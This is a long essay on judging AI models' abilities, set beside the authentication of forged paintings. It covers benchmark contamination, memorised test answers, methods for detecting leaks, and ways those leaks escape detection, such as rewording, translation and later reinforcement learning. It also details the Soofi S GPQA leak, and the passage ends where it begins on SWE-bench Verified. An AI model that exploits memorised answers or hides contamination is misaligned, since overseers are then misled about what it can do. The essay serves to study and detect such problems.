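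The "potemkin rate" measures how often a model makes mistakes when using concepts it has defined correctly. It was 0.40 for writing examples, 0.40 for editing them and 0.55 for classifying them. The classification rate is double the actual error rate, so that guessing, which would be wrong half the time, scores 1. The models therefore classified about 27% of examples wrongly, which is poor but much better than guessing.

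A more serious objection is that the measure has no control group. Mancoridis and colleagues assume that a person who defines a concept correctly understands it and can use it. But students often recite the definition of a Nash equilibrium correctly and then fail to find one in an exam. Some of the classification questions also required judgement, such as whether a Reddit post showed a particular psychological bias. If people who defined the concepts correctly still got about 20% of the same questions wrong, most of the models' errors would be of an ordinary human kind.

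The formal definition is also strict. It counts a single wrong answer after a correct set of keystone answers as a potemkin and doesn't separate a slip from a lasting misunderstanding. GPT-4o's rhyme looks more like a slip, because the model could explain the rule and recognize that it had broken it. The study shows that a correct definition was weak evidence that these models, all released by early 2025, could use a concept, but it doesn't show that their understanding was entirely illusory.

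### Competence and performance

The psychologist Chaz Firestone has argued that comparisons of people and machines should separate competence from performance. Competence is what a system knows or can do, while performance is what it does on a particular occasion. A child who can multiply may fail a test of a hundred multiplications because it allows only five minutes. Similarly, a model may fail a variant because the test demands something besides the skill in question.

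When Długosz and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B worked examples in a new layout, its accuracy on the arithmetic problems fell sharply and it often gave no answer at all. The problems hadn't changed, so the model could probably still do the arithmetic. The riddle experiment gave people as long as they liked but ran the models without their extended reasoning mode, in which a model writes out a long series of steps before it answers. Some of the models might have detected the missing tricks in that mode.

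People also missed about a fifth of the altered riddles, which needed only a plain reading, and nobody concludes from this that people can't reason. The same caution applies to a model's failures, although the models missed about half of these riddles.

The best-known dispute of this kind began in June 2025 with *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025). Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, on four puzzles whose difficulty can be increased step by step. In one of these, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, and never puts a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five discs need 31 moves and ten need 1,023.

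Each model solved puzzles well up to a certain size, beyond which its accuracy fell to almost zero. Close to that point, the models began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of their token allowance left. Giving the models the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi made no difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities.

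*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written mostly by the AI model Claude Opus, blamed the test. A complete list of moves takes about ten tokens per move, so thirteen discs would need around 82,000 tokens, more than several of the models' limit of 64,000. In another puzzle, the models had to get pairs of people across a river in a small boat. This is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, but the researchers had marked models wrong for failing to find a solution.

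Both criticisms are correct, but neither explains most of the failures. Most models' accuracy had collapsed before nine discs, and a list of moves for nine discs takes only about 5,000 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges this and suggests that the models stopped early to keep their answers short, an explanation that appears in one model's output. In the river puzzle, Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed with three pairs, which can cross in 11 moves.

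Mistakes made at a steady rate don't fully explain the collapse either. If a model makes mistakes at a steady rate and solves the five-disc puzzle, which takes 31 moves, 97% of the time, it should still solve the nine-disc puzzle in about 60% of attempts, because 511 moves is about 16.5 times as many and 0.97^16.5 ≈ 0.60. Something must have gone wrong more often as the puzzle grew, whether the model lost track of the discs or stopped writing out the moves.

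Lawsen also asked several models to write a computer program that prints the solution for 15 discs, and reported very high accuracy from a small number of trials. The models no longer have to list every move, but this changes what the test measures. The Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming textbooks, so a model could reproduce the program from memory. An examiner could instead show the model a position from the middle of the ten-disc puzzle and ask only for the next move. The answer would be a few tokens long, and a model that could follow the method should get it right from any position.

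## Dating the materials and dating the test

A model can't have memorised a question that nobody had written when its developer collected the training data. An examiner who knows both dates can therefore rule out a stored answer without changing the question. Dates help with paintings in a similar way, because no picture is older than the newest material its maker used. For most pigments, chemists know only roughly when sales began. They can learn more from radioactive materials, which decay at a known rate whatever a forger does.

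### Lead and radium in white paint

Artists have used lead white, a pigment made from lead metal, for more than two thousand years. Keisch, Feller and colleagues (1967) found a way to tell whether the lead in it was smelted centuries ago or within living memory.

Lead ore contains a little uranium, which decays through a series of other elements. One of them is radium-226, which decays in several steps into lead-210, a radioactive form of lead. Half of any amount of lead-210 decays in 22 years, its half-life, while the half-life of radium-226 is about 1,600 years. In the ore, radium produces new lead-210 as fast as the existing lead-210 decays, so the two have the same activity, meaning that equal numbers of their atoms decay each minute.

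Smelting upsets this balance. Lead-210 stays with the rest of the lead because it is chemically the same, but most of the radium goes into the waste. Keisch (1970), in *The Mysterious Box*, a booklet for the general public, puts the usual loss of radium at 90 to 95% and compares the series to lakes joined by waterfalls. If someone blocks most of the water from an upper lake, a small lake below it drains until the remaining trickle can keep it level. In the same way, the lead-210 in the metal declines until its activity matches that of the leftover radium:

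[Pb]t − [Ra] = ([Pb]0 − [Ra])e^(−λt)

[Pb]t is the activity of the lead-210 today, [Pb]0 is its activity when the lead left the ore, and t is the number of years since then. [Ra] is the activity of the radium, which changes little over a few centuries. λ is the decay constant of lead-210, ln 2 / 22, or about 0.0315 per year. The left side of the equation is the excess of lead-210 over radium, which halves every 22 years, so less than 2% of it remains after 132 years.

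Keisch and his colleagues dissolved a small sample of paint and counted the decays of the radium and of polonium-210, a product of lead-210 that is easier to measure and soon reaches the same activity. They gave their results in disintegrations per minute per gram of lead.

### Painting A and painting B

They explained the method with two imaginary paintings, each supposedly from the seventeenth century but possibly forged in 1922. Painting A has a polonium-210 activity of 2.0 and a radium-226 activity of 0.1, an excess of 1.9. Suppose it dates from 1650. By 1966, when they wrote the paper, the excess would have halved 316/22 = 14.4 times, so it must originally have been

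1.9 × 2^(316/22) ≈ 40,000

The highest starting values among their dated samples were between 100 and 200, and the most common was about 16, so the lead can't come from 1650. (The paper gives 100,000 to 1,000,000 for a seventeenth-century date, which fits only the first two decades of the century, but the 40,000 for 1650 is just as impossible.) If someone forged the picture in 1922, two half-lives before the measurement, the excess was originally 1.9 × 4 = 7.6, an ordinary value.

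Painting B has 1.5 of polonium-210 and 1.4 of radium-226, each with an error of 0.2. The difference is too small to measure, as expected in old lead. Modern lead could give the same figures if smelting had removed hardly any radium. In that case, lead from 1922 would have started with a lead-210 activity of about 1.4 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.8, only 1.3 times that of the radium. In the dated samples, the starting ratio ranged from about 6 to more than 1,000. Keisch and colleagues put the odds against a date after 1900 at better than 100 to 1. But the odds against a date later than the early nineteenth century were only about 3 to 1, so the test could hardly distinguish a Vermeer from a copy made in 1800.

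The equation looks as if it should give an exact age, but that would require [Pb]0, which nobody can measure any more. Assuming a typical value doesn't work because ores contain very different amounts of uranium. In twelve samples of ore, the activity of the polonium ranged from almost nothing to 170. Refined pigments vary just as much, as the first two rows of this table show:

| Source of the lead white | Date | Polonium-210 | Radium-226 |
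|---|---|---|---|
| American pigment | 1965 | 153 ± 6 | 0.15 ± 0.04 |
| English pigment | 1965 | 1.7 ± 0.3 | 0.04 ± 0.02 |
| American still life | 1933 | 4.9 ± 0.6 | 1.5 ± 0.3 |
| English landscape | 1850–60 | 2.1 ± 0.3 | 0.62 ± 0.15 |
| Dutch still life | 1700 | 2.34 ± 0.72 | 1.60 ± 0.39 |
| Painting, possibly Italian | Early 1600s | 2.81 ± 0.57 | 2.56 ± 0.47 |

The American pigment of 1965 was about 90 times as active as the English one. A chemist who assumed both had started at the same level would have dated them more than 140 years apart.

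In the ten dated samples from the eighteenth century or earlier, the two activities were about equal. In nearly all the twentieth-century paints, the polonium activity was clearly higher. The nineteenth century is less clear than the paper suggests, because in at least two of the eleven samples the errors are larger than the difference between the activities. The method can therefore label lead "old" or "modern", with an uncertain period in between.

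Other materials in the paint can also distort the result. When the researchers mixed 10% gypsum, a common filler, into lead white, the measured radium fell to about a quarter of its real value, which would make old paint look modern. Some mineral pigments are naturally radioactive and can make modern paint look old. A forger could probably defeat the test by making pigment from an old lead pipe, since a sixteenth-century English pipe had no measurable excess left.

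Van Meegeren evidently didn't do that. Keisch reports that the lead white in every suspected van Meegeren he and his colleagues tested was at most 30 or 40 years old. This mattered because, despite the confession and trial, a few people still believed some of the pictures were real Vermeers.

### Old canvas and modern oil

Van Meegeren painted on old canvases, so a test of the canvas alone would have supported his story. The American forger Robert Trotter did the same with a village scene signed "Sarah Honn" and dated 1866. In *Uncovering modern paint forgeries by radiocarbon dating* (2019), Laura Hendriks and colleagues tested a newer method on this known forgery.

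Plants take in carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon, from the air while they grow. After the harvest it decays with a half-life of about 5,700 years, so less than 4% of it decays in three centuries. The amount in the air also varied before 1950, so one measurement can fit several dates. The canvas fibre could date from any time between the late 1600s and the mid-1900s, according to Physics Today's *A speck of paint is enough to spot counterfeit art* (2019).

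Dating the oil in the paint gave a much clearer result. Nuclear weapons tests added a great deal of carbon-14 to the air from the early 1950s onwards, and the oil contained more than a plant could have taken in before then. The seeds it came from must have grown after the tests began, so the painting can't date from 1866. The researchers needed less than 200 micrograms of paint. Older methods needed milligrams, and removing that much can visibly damage a small picture.

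Varnish or a restorer's additions can blur the result because they contain other carbon. For canvas, Brock, Eastaugh and colleagues (2018) describe another source of delay in *Bomb-pulse radiocarbon dating of modern paintings on canvas*, a lag of several years between harvesting the fibres and finishing the picture. Excess carbon-14 can't be used to identify van Meegeren's forgeries, because he died in 1947, before the bomb pulse.

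### The Courtauld *Procuress*

In 2009 the Courtauld Gallery in London thought that its version of *The Procuress*, now attributed to van Meegeren, was a genuine old picture. Geoffrey Webb, who had helped to return looted art after the war, had given it to the Courtauld in 1960 as a van Meegeren forgery. But a new investigation found that the canvas was old and that a paint sample contained no modern pigment, and an X-ray showed nothing suspicious.

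A Courtauld curator concluded that the picture was probably from the seventeenth century, and a National Gallery curator agreed after examining it closely. It might have hung in Vermeer's house, since his mother-in-law owned a picture of the same subject (Bailey, 2009, *Courtauld “fake” exposed as a real Dutch period piece*).

Art History News' *Connoisseurship in Crisis?* gives a first-hand account of doubting this and investigating the picture for the BBC television series *Fake or Fortune?*. Aviva Burnstock of the Courtauld and Klaas Jan van den Berg of the Dutch cultural heritage agency then tested the medium that bound the pigment. Artdaily's *The Procuress* reports that the upper layers of paint contained Bakelite, an early plastic. According to Winterthur, Van Meegeren is the only forger known to have used it.

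The 2009 analysis may have been right about the pigments. Van Meegeren usually chose pigments that Vermeer could have bought, because he expected experts to check them, so the lack of modern pigments was weak evidence of age. A modern pigment in the original paint would have shown that the painting was a forgery, as titanium white did for a picture by the German forger Wolfgang Beltracchi. Passing a test is good evidence of authenticity only if a forgery would probably have failed it.

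### New arithmetic problems

An examiner wants a benchmark to be newer than the model's training material, which ends at the training cutoff. If a model does much better on questions published before its cutoff than on similar ones published afterwards, it may have memorised some of the earlier ones. This comparison works only if the new questions are no harder than the old ones.

The best-known early attempt to write new test problems is now mainly of historical interest. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) described GSM1k, a set of 1,205 problems written to resemble GSM8K, the benchmark of school arithmetic. The company Scale AI paid people to write the problems without help from any language model and kept the problems private.

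The researchers matched the new problems to the old ones by the number of steps and the size of the answers. People asked to pick out the one new problem among four old ones were right 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. In 15 minutes, another group solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones, so the new ones were, if anything, slightly easier. Two language models trained before GSM8K appeared did about equally well on both sets, although both models were weak at arithmetic.

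Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems, with the most consistent drops in the Phi and Mistral families. Models that assigned a higher probability to GSM8K's text tended to drop more, which suggests that they had memorised part of it. The correlation was moderate, and memorisation accounted for only some of the difference. The leading models of the time showed almost no drop.

Even the models with large drops had learned some arithmetic. Phi-2 did 6% worse on the new problems but still solved more than half of them, about as many as a model 25 times its size.

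### Programming problems with dates

A private set of questions eventually leaks or becomes too easy. To avoid this, *LiveCodeBench* (2024) continually adds problems from three programming contest websites and records when each one appeared, so an examiner can choose problems published after any model's cutoff. The model Codestral solved 36.5% of the problems published between May 2023 and January 2024 but only 28.3% of later ones. A DeepSeek model solved about 60% of one website's problems from May 2023 but almost none from September.

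The benchmark has since stopped receiving new problems. Vals AI's *LiveCodeBench* (2026) still described version 6 as the newest in September 2026, and that version ends in April 2025, according to *USA* (2026), a paper on training AI agents. GPT-5.5's training data runs to December 2025, so its score of 85.3% comes entirely from problems older than its cutoff. Claude Fable 5.1 leads with 90.5%, and Vals AI no longer tests new models because the scores are so high. The dates can no longer rule out that these models memorised the answers, though they don't prove it. Memorisation is still a real risk, as *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that some models reproduce whole benchmark questions with their reference answers after pretraining alone.

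Even with plenty of new problems, a drop after the cutoff may only mean that the problems got harder. *CurveShift* (2026) collected the results of 66 models on LiveCodeBench and found that they solved 83% of the easy problems, 45% of the medium ones and 18% of the hard ones. Suppose the older problems are 40% easy, 35% medium and 25% hard, while the newer ones are 25% easy, 40% medium and 35% hard. A model with these average success rates will score

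- 0.40 × 83% + 0.35 × 45% + 0.25 × 18% = 53% on the older problems
- 0.25 × 83% + 0.40 × 45% + 0.35 × 18% = 45% on the newer ones

It drops by 8 points, about as much as Codestral did, without having memorised anything.

As with variants, a control group can show how much harder the problems became. Here it consists of models with no cutoff near the same date, and the suspect's extra drop is

jump = (model − controls) before − (model − controls) after

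where each term is a score. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, calculated this for two older models on LiveCodeBench. GPT-4o had a jump of 9 points at its cutoff in October 2023, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet one of 9.5 points at its cutoff in April 2024. Neither had a significant jump at any of the five other dates tested. Harder problems can't easily explain why each model lost ground at its own cutoff, so contamination is the likely cause.

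### Recent knowledge that looks like memory

Zhang and Stadie also found that models can seem contaminated when they aren't. They used ForecastBench, a benchmark that keeps adding questions about future events, and tested five leading models only on questions whose answers became known at least 30 days after the models' training cutoffs, so no training data could have contained the answers. Even so, four of the five did significantly better on the earlier half of the questions than on the later half.

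The models had more information about the recent past. Training data that ends in March covers the candidates in an April election, but may contain nothing about those in a November one. This legitimate advantage shrinks the further an event is from the cutoff, so it looks much like the effect of memorised answers.

A model's scores alone can't separate forecasting skill from memory of the outcomes. Suppose a model makes probability forecasts about past events, and its average squared error on questions from before its training cutoff is 0.15. Without any memorised outcomes, the error might have been anywhere from 0.15 to 1. Memory could therefore have reduced the error by anywhere from 0 to 0.85, and asking more questions doesn't narrow that range.

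Partial memory can also help a lot. If a model that doesn't remember the outcome gives an event a 40% chance and the event happens, its squared error is (1 − 0.4)² = 0.36. A vague memory that moves the forecast halfway to certainty, to 70%, reduces the error to 0.09, which is three-quarters of the reduction that perfect memory would give.

For the same reason, equal scores before and after a cutoff don't prove that a test is uncontaminated. The older questions might be harder, and memorised answers might make up the difference. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) found no consistent drop in scores on recent editions, which is mildly reassuring because official exams probably change little in difficulty from year to year. *LongSocialBench* (2026), a benchmark about online discussions, also found no advantage on old material, but its old threads came from Stack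 Exchange and its new ones from Hacker News, and a difference between the two sites could easily have hidden an effect.

Zhang and Stadie checked their method on contamination they had planted, much as Keisch and his colleagues tested theirs on paint of known age. They trained two copies of one model on the same 95 million tokens, but removed the outcomes of events from one copy's documents. The copy trained with the outcomes showed a jump of 0.052 in its forecasting score at the planted cutoff, compared with 0.012 for the other.

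For current models, the results depended on the control. When the researchers compared five models with a well-matched control, none showed a significant effect. When they used GPT-3.5-Turbo, a much weaker model, the estimate for one of the five rose to 0.055, apparently because GPT-3.5-Turbo made little use of recent knowledge. GPT-5.5 showed a jump of 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff when they compared it with forecasts that related models had made in real time. But only 60 of the roughly 400 questions fell on one side of that date, and a comparison with models from other companies gave a jump of 0.034, which was not significant. The tests that found nothing could have missed an effect of 0.05 or more, so they do little to clear a model, just as the pigment analysis did little to clear *The Procuress*.

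The calculation also assumes that the published cutoff is right. A developer may add examples from after that date during finetuning, and a model with web access can look up an answer regardless of when its training ended.

### Old problems in new wording

A contest website records when it published a problem, but the problem may be decades older. A writer can take an exercise from an old textbook, give it a new story and enter it in next month's contest. The date is then as misleading as the old canvas under Trotter's paint, except that it makes old work look new. If models recognise such problems, their scores after the cutoff will be too high, and the drop from their scores before it will be too small.

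The closest evidence on this point comes from *Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2025), which used a language model to rewrite 400 LiveCodeBench problems so that the same program would still solve them. GPT-4 and GPT-4o had done worse on original problems from after their training cutoffs than on earlier ones, but they showed no clear drop on the rewritten versions.

The researchers found a similar pattern with scientific papers. When models had to fill in words missing from abstracts, three of them did 3.5 to 5.3 points worse on papers published after their cutoffs. When the questions instead required several steps of reasoning from the papers' theorems, eight other models did better on papers published after their cutoffs, by 2.2 points on average. The researchers suggest that recent papers may contain easier results, and the easier questions could be hiding some effect of memory.

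They also tested a model whose training data is public, using 40 papers known to be in that data. For each question, they estimated which of 10,000 training documents had most influenced the answer. The source paper ranked first for 77.5% of the missing-word questions but only 17.5% of the reasoning questions. Rewriting therefore seems to make a stored text less useful, so a model may benefit less from having seen an old problem if it is retold with a new story. But the altered riddles that models answered as if they were the originals show that familiar wording can still bring back a stored answer.

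### Practice for a type of test

An examiner may also compare models trained before and after a benchmark appeared. If the later models do better on it, they may have memorised the answers, or their developers may have given them more practice at that kind of question. GSM1k can't distinguish a model that practised school arithmetic from one that learned to reason more generally, because both should do equally well on old and new problems.

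Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, measured how much practice matters. They tested 56 models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters and fitted the formula

accuracy = r + α·max(0, log C − c) + θN

Here r is the score from guessing, C is the amount of computation used in pretraining, c is the amount below which a model does no better than guessing, and α is the rate of improvement above that amount. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for earlier ones, so θ is the newer models' advantage over earlier models that used the same amount of computation. This advantage was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 points on GSM8K.

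The researchers then gave every model the same extra training, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The newer models' advantage shrank to half a point on each benchmark, too little to distinguish from chance. When the researchers gave the extra training only to older models, those models gained a similar advantage over their untrained versions. Training both groups removed that advantage.

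Memorised test questions probably don't explain the newer models' advantage on MMLU. On ARC and HellaSwag, two other benchmarks, newer models had no clear advantage when the researchers scored models by the probability they assigned to each answer. The newer models did much better when the same questions had lettered options, as in MMLU. The questions and answers hadn't changed, so the newer models were probably better at multiple-choice tests.

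Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues consider this kind of practice acceptable, or at least unavoidable, and recommend giving all models the same training before comparing them. Equal scores after that training don't show that the newer models gained nothing useful from their earlier practice. A user who wants a model to answer questions without further training benefits from the practice it has already had. Training on 600,000 mathematics problems could well teach a model some mathematics, even if training on 100,000 multiple-choice questions mostly teaches it how to take the test.

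## Records of origin and leaked answers

A benchmark newer than a model's training data can't have leaked into it, but many of the benchmarks people quote are older. An examiner has to find out whether the questions in those older benchmarks were in the training data. Art dealers have a similar task when they trace where a painting has been since it left the artist's studio.

### False papers

Provenance researchers try to name every owner of a picture and to support each name with a document, such as a bill of sale, a dealer's stock book, an exhibition catalogue or a label on the back of the canvas. Few old pictures have a complete record, so a gap doesn't prove forgery. A document is most convincing when it comes from a source the seller couldn't have tampered with, such as a museum's archive.

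John Drewe, a British confidence trickster, corrupted the archives that experts used to check where paintings came from. From the late 1980s he sold pictures that the painter John Myatt had made in the styles of modern artists such as Alberto Giacometti and Ben Nicholson. Drewe posed as a wealthy researcher and gave the Tate Gallery £20,000 for its archive. After gaining access there and at other London collections, he planted forged letters and receipts among the real ones and put photographs of Myatt's pictures into old exhibition catalogues. An expert who looked up one of the paintings would then find seemingly independent support for it. Myatt had used household emulsion, which a laboratory could have recognised, but the papers were so convincing that buyers had little reason to ask for a test. Drewe's former partner eventually gave the police incriminating documents, and in 1999 a London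 court sentenced Drewe to six years in prison.

The German forger Wolfgang Beltracchi invented a collection. His wife Helene said her grandfather had bought the pictures before the war from Alfred Flechtheim, a Jewish dealer who fled Germany in 1933. Flechtheim's stock had been scattered, so missing paperwork seemed natural. Beltracchi put false Flechtheim collection labels on the backs of the pictures. The couple also photographed Helene, dressed as her grandmother, sitting in front of several forgeries, and made the print on old paper.

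In 2006 an auction house in Cologne sold one of these pictures, which Heinrich Campendonk had supposedly painted in 1914, for almost €2.9 million. The buyer wanted more proof, and a laboratory found titanium white, a pigment that painters couldn't buy in 1914. A specialist also recognised the Flechtheim labels as false. Other Beltracchi forgeries had the same labels and family story, so the evidence against this picture also counted against those.

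In AI, the developer usually holds the only record of what went into a model, and most developers keep it private. An art dealer hopes to find a document that links a picture to the artist, whereas a developer hopes to search the training data for test questions and find none. If the search finds none, the data may not contain any, or the search may have missed them.

### Searching the training text

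The simplest search looks for runs of text that appear in both the test and the training data. OpenAI counted a shared run of 13 words as contamination for GPT-3 and a shared run of 50 characters for GPT-4, according to *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023).

This kind of search is fast, but it misses reworded questions. Suppose a test includes the question "A train leaves at 9:40 and arrives at 13:15. How long is the journey?" and a web page includes "If a train departs at 9:40 and gets in at 13:15, what is its travel time?" The longest run of words they share is "at 9:40 and", so a search for runs of eight words will miss the match. The search can also produce false matches. Yang and colleagues give the example of two unrelated algebra questions that match because both offer the options "True, True", "False,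 False", "True, False" and "False, True".

Developers can also search by meaning. A program turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Developers then have to decide how similar two texts must be to count as a match. A strict threshold misses reworded questions, while a loose one flags every question on the same subject.

*Rufus-Air* (2026), an account of how one team finetuned an open model, describes a fairly thorough search for test questions in the training data. The team searched for every eight-word phrase from every problem in several mathematics competitions and a set of science questions. It also compared embeddings and checked each very similar training example by hand. The team concluded that large-scale contamination was very unlikely but that no such filter can rule out every leak. The search also covered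 only the team's own training examples. Test questions could have entered earlier, when another developer pretrained the team's starting model, GLM-4.5-Air-Base, much as a painting's origin can be uncertain when its last owner has excellent records but bought it from someone who has none.

Yang and colleagues measured how much training on reworded test questions can inflate scores. They had a language model reword the questions until a word search no longer matched them to the originals, then finetuned other models on the reworded versions. A Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters rose from 54.8% to 85.9% on the original MMLU questions, and from 28.7% to 95.3% on GSM8K. The exposure was very heavy, with 16 passes through the reworded MMLU questions, so these figures show what is possible rather than what usually happens.

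Reworded test questions can enter training data unintentionally. *The Illusion of Reasoning* (2026) points out that a model trained on another model's output may receive close imitations of test items. For example, Yang and colleagues found that CodeAlpaca, a set of programming exercises written by GPT-3.5, contained reworded versions of 12.8% of the problems in the HumanEval programming benchmark.

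### A leak in open data

In July 2026, a German consortium released Soofi S, an open model with about 30 billion parameters, and documented its training data in unusual detail. Outsiders who searched the data soon found reworded questions from GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions, and its best-known subset, GPQA Diamond. Some were in English and others in machine-translated German. The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026) describes the discovery and the consortium's response.

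Many benchmarks come with separate training questions, which developers may use, and test questions, which they should not. The consortium meant to use the training questions. It took them from 25 benchmarks, reworded them and added them to its data so that the model would learn the format of such tests. But GPQA has only test questions, and Hugging Face, the website that hosts it, had given the whole set the default label "train". The consortium's software selected questions by label, so it picked up GPQA's test questions too. Beltracchi faked his labels deliberately, whereas this one was wrong by accident, but in both cases somebody trusted a label without checking what it was attached to.

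Nobody noticed the leak during training. The model's GPQA score rose steadily from 32.3 to 43.4 points, which looked much like its progress on other tests. When the consortium checked the rest of its practice questions, it found the same mistake with three more benchmarks, none of which it had used to evaluate the model. It published a revised report, removed GPQA from the results of all the models it compared, and said the ranking stayed the same. It now compares its training data with the test questions themselves.

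The consortium also pointed to a separate evaluation by Ellamind, which used questions that had never been public and confirmed the model's results. This is useful evidence, but Ellamind belongs to the consortium, and The Decoder doesn't give the scores. The original announcement gave Soofi S a 9.6-point lead on GPQA Diamond over an Nvidia model with the same architecture, but that claim is no longer supported because nobody can tell how much of the lead came from the leak.

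Nicolas Flores Herr, a member of the project, argues that the incident shows the value of open data. He has a good case, because outsiders couldn't have found the reworded questions this way if the data had been closed. For the same reason, the absence of similar reports about closed models is weak evidence that their data is cleaner.

### Looking for traces in the model

When the training data is secret, an examiner can look for traces of it in the model's output. For example, the examiner can give the model the start of a test question and see whether it completes the question word for word, as researchers did with the riddles. A match is only moderately good evidence, because much of a question can often be predicted from its beginning.

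*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* uses a stronger version. The researchers gave four pretrained models, not yet tuned for conversation, a few solved examples and one test question, and let them keep writing after they had answered. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, sometimes continued with the next questions in the test, in order and with the correct answers, though none of these had been in its input. It even reproduced the misspelling "examble" from one of the original programming problems.

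The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced all of it, including the options and the reference answer. By that standard, ERNIE reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval, 80.1% of GSM8K and 34.6% of GPQA's main set. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1%, 0.8% and none of the same three tests, respectively. Such long exact matches are very hard to explain without exposure to the test. They made an exception for WinoGrande, whose questions come in pairs that differ by one word, so a model that sees one can work out the other. All four models reproduced about 13% of WinoGrande, including those with few matches elsewhere.

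They also looked for traces in Kimi K3.1 Pro, a finished model that works as an agent. One task on the benchmark Terminal-Bench asks for a piece of four-part choral music. When asked to list its instructions, the model included the permitted range of notes for each voice, which the hidden tests check but the instructions never mention. This is weaker evidence than it seems, since harmony textbooks give the usual ranges of choir voices. An earlier audit provides better evidence, because the model still followed a hidden rule after researchers edited a task file to contradict it.

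An examiner can also hide one of the wrong options in a multiple-choice question, tell the model which answer is right, and ask for the missing text. A model that can work out the right answer is still unlikely to produce the exact wording of a wrong one unless it has seen the question. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* tried this with six models on 513 MMLU questions, and on average they reproduced the hidden option word for word 14.2% of the time. Some of these matches may be guesses, because the fourth option is easy to infer when the other three are "True, True", "False, False" and "True, False".

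The same study's headline figure, that 72.5% of questions showed signs of memorisation, is much less convincing. It includes questions where the model filled in one missing word, which is often easy from context, and options where only half the words matched. By this looser measure, DeepSeek-R1 had the highest rate of the six models, 76.6%, although it didn't reproduce a single option exactly. It answered only 29% of the study's ordinary MMLU questions correctly, barely better than guessing, so the researchers' software may have misread its output.

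A likelihood test uses the probabilities a model assigns to a text to judge whether the model has memorised it. A memorised passage should have few surprising tokens, so a popular method checks whether even the least probable tokens in a question were fairly probable. But a passage can also be predictable because it uses common phrases, so the examiner needs to compare the result with similar questions that the model certainly hasn't seen.

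### The published order of the questions

Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, found a way to avoid that problem. In many benchmarks the order of the questions has no meaning, so a model that has never seen the benchmark should be no more likely to assign a high probability to the published order than to any other. A model trained on the benchmark's file may have learned which question follows which, and so may assign the published order a higher probability.

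The examiner joins the questions into one long text, records the probability the model gives it, and repeats this with the questions shuffled m times. Then

p = (number of shuffled versions more probable than the published one + 1) / (m + 1)

Suppose the examiner makes 99 shuffled versions and the model assigns the published order a higher probability than any of them. Then p is 1/100, so a clean model would produce this result only one time in a hundred. Few methods of detecting contamination have a known false alarm rate.

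Stronger evidence would need an enormous number of shuffles, since a p of one in a million takes about a million of them. Oren and colleagues therefore divide the test into blocks of neighbouring questions and shuffle within each block. For every block they calculate

s = log P(published order) − average log P(shuffled orders)

For a clean model, s should average zero across the blocks. If s is consistently positive, even slightly, an ordinary statistical test can give very strong evidence of contamination with about 50 shuffles per block.

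To test the method, the researchers trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on Wikipedia text in which they had planted ten test sets, each between one and 100 times. The method reliably detected the test sets planted at least ten times and sometimes detected one planted only twice. The researchers also tried it on four public models of the time and found little sign of widespread contamination.

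The guarantee holds only if the order of the questions is arbitrary. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) applied the method to several open models with about 7 billion parameters and flagged multilingual benchmarks including XQuAD. XQuAD has several questions about each passage. If the published file keeps those questions together, even a model that was never trained on the benchmark may assign that order a higher probability, so this result warrants some caution. The method can also miss a real leak if a developer shuffled the questions before training, or if the questions came one at a time from different web pages, because the training data then doesn't contain the published order.

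Each method needs a different kind of access:

| Method | What the examiner needs | What can mislead it |
|---|---|---|
| Matching runs of words | The training data | Rewording, translation, standard phrases |
| Comparing meanings | The training data | A poorly chosen limit, some translations |
| Word-for-word recall | Permission to prompt the model | Questions learned in other words |
| Hidden options | Permission to prompt the model | Options that are easy to guess |
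| Likelihood | The probability of each token | Predictable text, translation |
| Order of questions | The probability of each token and the published file | Shuffling, a natural order |

### How later training hides a leak

Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (*Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, 2026) finetuned four small open models on Arabic translations of MMLU's test questions and tested them in English. All four improved. Mistral 7B rose from 57.7% to 69.0%, and Qwen3-1.7B from 55.3% to 58.1%. A likelihood test in English identified the translated questions no better than guessing. A hidden-option test gave a strong signal for the Llama model but little for the others.

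Part of the improvement may have come from practice, because the models that received more translated test questions also received more multiple-choice questions overall. Abbas and colleagues did not train a comparison group on the same number of Arabic questions from outside the test. Gemma's score started at 22.0%, below the 25% expected from guessing, so it may simply have learned to answer in the right format. Still, the experiment shows that a check in English can fail to detect training on translated questions.

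Ordinary training can also remove the traces of a leak. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that existing methods could at first detect test questions in a model's finetuning data, but most of the signals they rely on had faded after a short period of reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards better answers. Since many developers use reinforcement learning, a leak can become hard to detect without anyone trying to hide it. In another experiment, the researchers finetuned advanced reasoning models on test questions with worked solutions as the last step of training. Most methods did little better than chance on these models.

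### The end of SWE-bench Verified

In August 2024, OpenAI helped create SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 problems from the software-repair benchmark SWE-bench. Each problem comes from one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the project's code and a description of a fault, and writes a repair. The problem counts as solved if the repaired program passes tests that the model can't see. By early 2026, the best score was 80.9%.

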